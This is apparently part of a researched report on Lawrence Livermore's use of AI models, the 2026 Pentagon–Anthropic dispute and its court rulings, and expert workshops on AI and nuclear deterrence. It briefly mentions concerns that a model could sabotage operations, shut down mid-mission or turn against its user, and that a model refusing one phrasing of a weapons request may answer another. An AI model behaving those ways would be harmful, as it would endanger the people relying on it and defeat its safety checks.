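The dispute that threatened Livermore's use of Claude started at the Pentagon. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still banned two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require its AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until February 27 to agree, and the company refused on February 26, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a later court opinion.

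The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses of an important tool, Michigan Public reported in *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Amodei replied that the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use and gave the company no say in operations. Anthropic also said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance would violate fundamental rights. According to a Washington Post account cited in Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (2026), the dispute reached its critical point over whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an incoming missile in a hypothetical nuclear attack.

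About an hour before Hegseth's deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to "immediately cease" using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk and said no military contractor could do business with it.

Reports differ on how long civilian agencies had to stop using Anthropic's technology. PBS reported that most had to stop at once, while the Pentagon had six months to phase it out. Nextgov's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026) said the six months covered civilian agencies too. Livermore belongs to the Energy Department, so it could have lost Claude immediately or kept it until late August, depending on which report is right.

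On the day of the order, Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) listed Livermore among places whose staff had access to Claude. A week later an NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the Energy Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology," but did not say whether anyone had switched Claude off.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws against it. Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026) reported that Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco paused Trump's government-wide order on March 26, four weeks after he gave it. On August 27 she made the block permanent. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported her findings that the government had wanted to make a public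 example of Anthropic for criticizing it and had no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model."

In the other case, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation on September 25 by two votes to one. The majority was concerned that a model with too many restrictions might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company does not become a supply-chain risk under that law by openly enforcing limits on its own product, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

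Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably grant one because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The Washington ruling concerns the Pentagon's own information systems, including contractors' use of Claude in them. It could affect a Livermore team working on such a system, but it does not cover the laboratory as a whole. Lin's ruling, which was still in effect in late September, blocks the order that covered the whole laboratory. Livermore therefore seems free to use Claude, although Lin's ruling does not require the Energy Department to keep paying for it.

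### Which models Livermore uses in December 2026

The public record does not show whether Livermore still uses Claude. MeriTalk reported that some agencies started removing Anthropic's products soon after the order. Neither the laboratory nor NNSA appears to have announced the result of the department's review. Livermore may have kept Claude throughout, since Lin paused the order so quickly, or dropped it and never brought it back.

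No public list of the laboratory's other models exists either. OpenAI says its reasoning models are available on Venado to all three weapons laboratories, but o3 dates from 2025 and a newer model may have replaced it. Livermore's staff clearly still work with such tools. LLNL (2026) reported that on July 10, 2026, nearly 100 students, mentors and staff joined colleagues from other Energy Department sites for hands-on training with AI agents.

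Anthropic is still looking for government customers. According to its *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026), on November 30 it offered its newest models, including Claude Mythos 5.2, to approved public-sector cybersecurity teams through Amazon's government cloud. The offer makes a return to Livermore more plausible but doesn't show that one has happened.

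### Budil's case for testing before regulating

Budil thinks the national laboratories should help decide which AI models are dangerous and how. Livermore employs experts on nuclear, chemical and biological threats, cyberattacks and space. As new models appear, she told Scripps News, these experts can work out how an adversary might use them. If they find an outcome that would be very bad for the public, they can help the company "rein in" the model. She prefers this to "regulating up front" because it adds guardrails only where someone has found a need and preserves the models' other benefits.

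A year later she put more weight on the relationship with the companies. She told Haelle that since they now build some of the most powerful technology, the question is how to work with them "not as providers but as peers," so that the public benefits and the government understands the risks. "Maybe we can't wait for a new AI rules-and-regulations order to emerge," she said.

Her best argument is that a company can hire biologists and security researchers, but it can't lawfully recruit people who know nuclear weapons secrets and have them test a chatbot in an ordinary office. People without that knowledge might write a general rule that blocks harmless physics and misses the questions that matter.

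The arrangement gives the laboratory a conflict of interest, because it would judge companies whose products it uses and wants early access to. Budil called the relationship "win-win" and said each side found the other's work "incredibly interesting and cool." People who feel that way may still test a model honestly, but they have something to lose if they report that it is too dangerous to use. Los Alamos has already been both tester and customer, having assessed o1 and later hosted another model from the same series.

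Livermore's funding and experience are good reasons to let it test models. It earns its money from NNSA and doesn't profit when a company sells more AI, and regular use teaches its staff things about a model that an occasional inspector would miss. These are weaker reasons to let the laboratory and the company decide between themselves what to do about the results.

A policy proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would separate these jobs. The national laboratories would join other agencies in setting hazard levels for AI and the safeguards required at each level, much as the Energy Department already does for nuclear facilities. Independent examiners inside the companies would then check compliance. This would use Budil's experts without making their influence depend on a company's goodwill. But the agencies would have six months just to publish the levels, and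 models can change a great deal in that time, which is why waiting for rules worries Budil.

Voluntary access is also easy to lose. A company can stop providing early access to its models if the findings become inconvenient, and Budil describes nothing that would prevent this. In 2026, however, the government tried to end the relationship. The Pentagon treated Anthropic as a supplier that had to accept its customer's terms rather than as a peer. As the head of a contractor, Budil could not have overruled the president's order.

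Using several suppliers would reduce this risk. Installing models on the laboratories' own machines would also help, because a copy on Venado keeps working when a company closes an account. But the company could still refuse to provide newer models, and a president could still order the laboratories to remove the old one. A law requiring companies to submit their models for testing would address the company's refusal but not the president's order.

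Secrecy may be the hardest problem to solve. The public can't read the tests that Livermore's experts use to judge a model safe, and may never hear of the dangers they find. Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers criticized its strategy as "ad-hoc." The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues against accepting consequential AI outputs entirely on "institutional faith."

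The nuclear classifier is a partial answer because Anthropic published its error rates while the indicators stayed secret. The company also planned to share the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Independent examiners with security clearances could go further by repeating the tests. Everyone else would still have to trust the examiners, but would not be relying only on the company and its customer.

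In the Anthropic case, the government's own lawyers told Judge Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. If so, no amount of early testing could prove that a model will never fail or turn against its user. Budil's experts would usually be asking an easier question, whether a model gives real help to someone who wants to build a weapon. They can ask the model for that help and judge its answer, though a model that refuses one version of a request may still answer another.

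## The Center for Global Security Research on AI and nuclear deterrence

CGSR has invited outside experts to discuss AI and nuclear deterrence since at least 2018. Its workshops in September 2018, January 2024 and December 2025 give a fair picture of what the experts thought and how the discussion changed.

The summaries do not represent the position of the laboratory or the government. The first attributes its views to individual participants, and the other two carry their own disclaimers.

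### Three workshops

CGSR organized the 2018 workshop with the nonprofit Technology for Global Security. It asked policymakers, scholars, technical experts and people from private companies whether the United States should change its approach to nuclear deterrence because of AI. In *Assessing the Strategic Effects of Artificial Intelligence*, Gasser, Loss and Reddie report that some participants thought an AI arms race had already begun. Others thought people were exaggerating AI's effects, since neural networks often misread data and nobody could explain their results. The group had little direct evidence and thought it was too early for firm judgments about the long term.

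In January 2024, 14 months after ChatGPT's release, more than 50 people from the United States and allied countries discussed how AI and the security environment might shape each other. They focused mostly on competition with China and Russia, on allies and on regulation, and only one of the seven panels dealt with nuclear stability. Buchanan, Christenson and colleagues report in *Techno-Optimism, Geopolitics, and the Future of AI* that this panel concluded that AI competition and the use of AI in nuclear command "poses little risk to stability," although it would change the nuclear landscape.

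That is the most confident conclusion about AI and nuclear weapons from any of the three workshops, but the panelists undercut it by calling the risks highly uncertain and saying that AI would upset stability if it made nuclear forces much easier to destroy. Their conclusion makes most sense as a judgment about AI at the time, when it had no power to launch anything.

Brandon Kirk Williams, a senior fellow at the Center for Global Security Research, helped prepare the 2024 summary. His page on the center's site describes a research agenda on quantum technology and AI. The publications listed there run to December 2023 and are mostly about quantum technology, cybersecurity and competition with China. None is about AI and nuclear deterrence.

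Participants in the December 2025 workshop discussed how to measure the strategic balance among the United States, Russia and China, and whether the United States was gaining or losing. Roberts was one of nine people who prepared the summary, *The Dynamic Tripolar Strategic Balance* (Arroyo, Buchanan and colleagues), which doesn't give the number of participants. The participants thought the balance had shifted against the United States over the past decade and would probably continue to. One panel thought the country had the technical ability to adapt its nuclear forces but lacked the political will.

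The 22-page summary mentions AI in one sentence, which notes that Russia invaded Ukraine just as AI was advancing rapidly, putting Russia at a disadvantage in developing it. Other panels discussed tracking missiles, warning of attack and protecting command systems, but the summary doesn't connect any of these to AI. The workshop therefore can't be cited for a finding on how AI affects deterrence. It is relevant here because its participants endorsed a military mission that AI could make easier.

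### Finding hidden and mobile missiles

A country has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Some countries protect this ability by moving missiles on trucks or hiding them in submarines. AI could help an attacker find the missiles by sorting satellite images, drone video and other data quickly enough to track a moving launcher.

The idea was familiar before the 2018 workshop. The meeting's reading list, *Annotated Bibliography for Workshop* (Loss 2018), summarized an argument by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press that accurate weapons and better remote sensing had already made nuclear forces harder to protect. The participants thought AI might let an advanced power destroy an enemy's nuclear forces with conventional weapons and use missile defenses against whatever survived.

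Participants considered talk of an actual disarming strike premature and worried more about the belief that one was possible. A government that feared such a strike might prepare to launch its missiles on first warning, or build new kinds of missile. They cited Vladimir Putin's boasts about weapons that could evade American defenses as an example of the second response.

Zachary Davis, a CGSR senior fellow, drew on the workshop for his paper *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield* (Davis 2019). He put the fear of surprise attack first among AI's possible effects on stability. But he thought an attacker with slightly better odds of destroying nearly all of an enemy's weapons would still face catastrophe, and he concluded that "the fundamental calculus of deterrence remains sturdy."

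An invented example shows why the word "nearly" matters so much. Suppose a country has 50 mobile launchers and an attacker destroys each one with probability p, independently of the others. On average 50 × (1 − p) launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is

P(no survivors) = p^50

If an attacker has an independent 90% chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, five survive on average and the chance that none survives is about 0.5%. If the chance of destroying each launcher is 98%, one survives on average and the chance that none survives is about 36%. To have a 99% chance of destroying all 50, the attacker would need about a 99.98% chance of destroying each one.

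In a real attack, the launchers' fates would be linked. One software error or jammed satellite could hide many launchers at once. Decoys also link them, because a weapon used on a decoy can't hit a real launcher, and a decoy that fools the tracking software once will probably fool it again. Movement links them too, because the remaining crews would scatter or fire after the first explosions, so the attacker's chance of hitting the last launcher would depend on how soon after those explosions it struck.

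Shared errors make extreme results more likely in both directions. Suppose the tracking system works well half the time, with p at 0.98, but has a hidden flaw the other half, with p at 0.82. Five launchers still survive on average, but the chance that none survives rises from 0.5% to about 18%, which would worry a leader who might be attacked. A leader considering an attack would worry about the flawed case, in which nine launchers survive on average, because the attacker can't know in advance which case applies.

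The 2024 panel paid more attention than the 2018 participants to how AI could help the side that is hiding. A decoy could use AI to imitate the signals of a real launcher or the sound of a submarine. The panelists thought the main result might be an arms race between decoys and systems for identifying them. They also expected AI to improve underwater sensors, but noted that signals travel poorly through saltwater.

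Outside work supports their caution. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that locating a launcher isn't enough to destroy it. The attacker has to track all the launchers at once across a large country, send their positions to its weapons and hit the launchers before they move. At sea, it would need so many sensors that it would also have to wait for better batteries and smaller electronics. Better image recognition alone won't solve these problems, though they aren't permanent.

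### Less time to decide

The 2018 participants worried that AI could speed up attacks and leave leaders few chances to stop a war from escalating. Davis illustrated this with the Cuban Missile Crisis. On October 19, 1962, General Curtis LeMay told President Kennedy that he saw no solution except immediate military action, but diplomats resolved the crisis later that month. Davis feared that a faster process would have favored LeMay's advice, partly because the battlefield systems militaries were planning would not account for diplomacy.

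Countries may also differ in which mistake they fear most. Loss's reading list included an article by Lora Saalman, who argued that Chinese analysts worried more than American ones about failing to notice a stealthy attack. Launching on warning is one remedy, but it makes false alarms more dangerous.

AI could also give leaders more time. Horowitz notes that if software recognized a missile launch sooner, a president would have longer to think about it. Leaders would gain time overall only if warning improved faster than attacks sped up, and nobody at the workshops claimed to know whether it would.

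The European Leadership Network's *Nuclear decision-making, complexity and emerging and disruptive technologies* (2022), a study by Durkalec, Peczeli and Radzinsky of CGSR, found that new technologies would probably make nuclear decisions more complex. But they thought strategic, legal, moral and emotional factors might outweigh technology in many cases. For example, even if technology gave a leader 20 minutes to decide instead of 10, the leader would still have to judge whether the enemy intended to attack.

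### Bad advice inside nuclear command systems

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the systems that warn of attack and carry decisions to nuclear forces. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) notes that automation has been part of nuclear operations for decades. In 1983 the Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, distrusted the computer and reported a malfunction to his superiors.

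The 2018 participants thought it "highly unlikely" that any government would knowingly let AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, because leaders of every kind want to keep that power. They were much less sure that AI's advice would be sound. An enemy could change a neural network's answer by altering data in a way no person would notice. Davis thought such tampering might be AI's greatest weakness, and that AI made mistakes too often for decisions affecting strategic stability. He also feared that an AI-guided cyberattack on NC3 could convince a government that it had to use its weapons before losing them.

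The 2024 panel was less worried. It agreed that hidden biases could mislead decision-makers and that trust in AI would have to grow before governments relied on it. But it classed early warning as a "low-risk" use, alongside maintenance and logistics. That is hard to accept after the Petrov case, because a false warning may reach a president who has only minutes to respond, which is far more dangerous than a bad maintenance forecast that wastes a spare part.

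The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* likewise expects AI to enter NC3 first through early-warning sensors and decision-support tools. It agrees that better detection could strengthen deterrence, but only if governments manage hazards such as "automation bias," people's tendency to trust a machine over their own judgment. Horowitz adds that developers would have to train a warning system largely on simulated attacks, since there are no records of large real ones. Keeping a human in charge may therefore not be enough. Petrov could overrule his computer because he doubted it, but an officer who has seen a system be right for years may trust it too much to do the same.

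Workshop participants in 2024 also thought that false statements by chatbots and attacks on their data "will prevent" the US government from using language models in national security work. This prediction was wrong. By August 2025 an OpenAI model was running on a classified supercomputer at Los Alamos, although language models still had these weaknesses.

Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that the Pentagon has used AI for intelligence and planning in recent operations but has given nuclear uses a lower priority, with some work on cybersecurity for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). They also note that China publicly agreed with the United States in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. So far this supports the 2018 judgment about launch authority, but it provides little evidence of how good AI advice would be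 in a crisis.

### Conventional and cyber power

AI could also affect nuclear deterrence by changing who would win a war fought without nuclear weapons. In 2018 participants thought AI would help stability if it made conventional deterrence more credible, and harm it if mistakes in a regional war caused the fighting to spread. Davis expected the United States and its allies to gain first, as AI helped them get past Russian and Chinese defenses. He thought rivals would catch up, and that a rough balance might then help stability. The danger was that the losing side in a regional war might use nuclear weapons to avoid defeat.

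Neither Davis nor the workshop participants thought AI would clearly favor attackers or defenders in cyberspace. AI could help an intruder explore a network and help the owner detect the intrusion. Using it to protect command systems could improve stability.

The 2024 panel raised the risk that an attack meant to disable China's conventional forces could look like the start of a nuclear attack, because China links its nuclear and conventional command systems. Better defenses may not solve this problem. The panelists saw the linking as a way to complicate American planning. They also reported that Russian analysts were studying whether AI would make Russia's nuclear forces more vulnerable to American conventional weapons.

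Davis had written that the United States and its allies still had conventional superiority, which AI would probably extend. The 2025 participants, however, thought conventional deterrence had eroded in Europe and Asia, and that the United States had failed to adapt in cyberspace. They blamed doubts about American resolve, China's military buildup and weak arms production. Davis may still have been right about AI, but its benefits had not outweighed these problems.

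### The dispute over better tracking

Participants in 2018 discussed the ability to find an enemy's nuclear weapons mainly as a danger, but participants in 2025 generally valued damage limitation, a policy that depends on that ability. Damage limitation means reducing the harm an enemy's nuclear forces could do, by destroying them before launch or intercepting them afterwards. The 2025 panelists said it requires, among other things, surveillance to track mobile launchers, ways to hunt submarines, attacks on nuclear command systems and missile defense.

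The panelists' case starts with extended deterrence, the promise to defend allies. An enemy may doubt that a president would risk American cities for Japan or Poland. The promise is more believable if the United States could greatly reduce the enemy's retaliation. The panelists wanted enough of this damage limitation to strengthen American resolve and leave the enemy unsure, which they distinguished from eliminating the threat altogether.

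They also feared too much nuclear stability, because if China were certain that neither side could ever gain from nuclear war, it might feel safer starting a conventional war over Taiwan. One panel therefore said the United States should seek advantage and "optimum instability," so that its rivals could not be confident that a war would stay conventional. Kroenig, a political scientist outside CGSR, makes the related argument that the effects of a new technology depend on who has it. He wants the United States to keep both its lead in innovation and its second-strike capability.

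Many stability theorists object that a vulnerable country may become hasty instead of cautious. If its leaders think they could lose their missiles, they have a reason to fire early in a crisis or let local commanders fire. The other side knows this and has a reason to attack sooner, even if neither side wants a war. Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto, in a report for a Dutch research center, think that people often exaggerate the dangers of new technologies, but they regard threats to second-strike capability as real.

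The 2025 summary itself contains evidence for the objection. It reports that Russia and China seem to think they are still vulnerable to an American nuclear first strike, and that this is a key reason for their choice of forces. One panel thought China was expanding its arsenal to cancel the American advantage in damage limitation. If so, the policy is helping to cause the buildup that makes the policy more expensive. Some participants doubted that the United States would keep paying for it, or that it was the right priority, although the general view was that it was worth the cost.

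The launcher example shows why the dispute is hard to settle. When p rises from 0.90 to 0.98, the average number of surviving launchers falls from five to one, which could save millions of American lives. But the chance that none survive rises from 0.5% to 36%, which could terrify the country that owns them. An American president might still refuse to attack, since there would be a 64% chance that at least one launcher survived. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Nikita Lalwani questioned whether a president would trust an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders can't count on such doubts, though, and might prepare for an attack.

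AI could make those preparations more dangerous. Horowitz argues that countries confident in their second-strike capability are less likely to use AI in risky ways, such as speeding up a nuclear response. If he is right, American progress in tracking missiles could push Russia or China to automate more of their own warning and command systems. He admits there is hardly any evidence yet. The 2025 panelists listed faster retaliation among the ways rivals try to defeat damage limitation, but treated it as an obstacle for American planners. It also endangers the United States, because a system built to retaliate within minutes leaves less time to discover a false alarm.

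The workshop did not settle on one goal. Another 2025 panel preferred "strategic stability" to parity as a guide for American forces and wanted to protect the country's second-strike capability. Strategic stability is compatible with damage limitation if it requires only America's forces to be secure, but not if Russia and China must feel secure too. The summary, which Roberts helped prepare, attributes "optimum instability" to a panel, so the phrase can't be taken as his view.

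Roberts is more cautious in the work published under his own name. *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies, Multi-domain Complexity, and Strategic Stability* (Roberts, 2021) is a review of research on how new technologies affect stability. According to the Council on Geostrategy's *Emerging disruptive technologies*, he found that scholars profoundly disagreed about the effect on deterrence.

Both sides of the dispute may also expect too much of AI. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) sees a great deal of hype in claims that AI will transform deterrence. If tracking improves less than people expect, the United States will gain little protection from it, but Russia and China may still react to the tracking ability they fear the United States has. The 2018 participants had already recognized that one side's belief that the other could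 disarm it can be destabilizing, even if such a strike is impossible.
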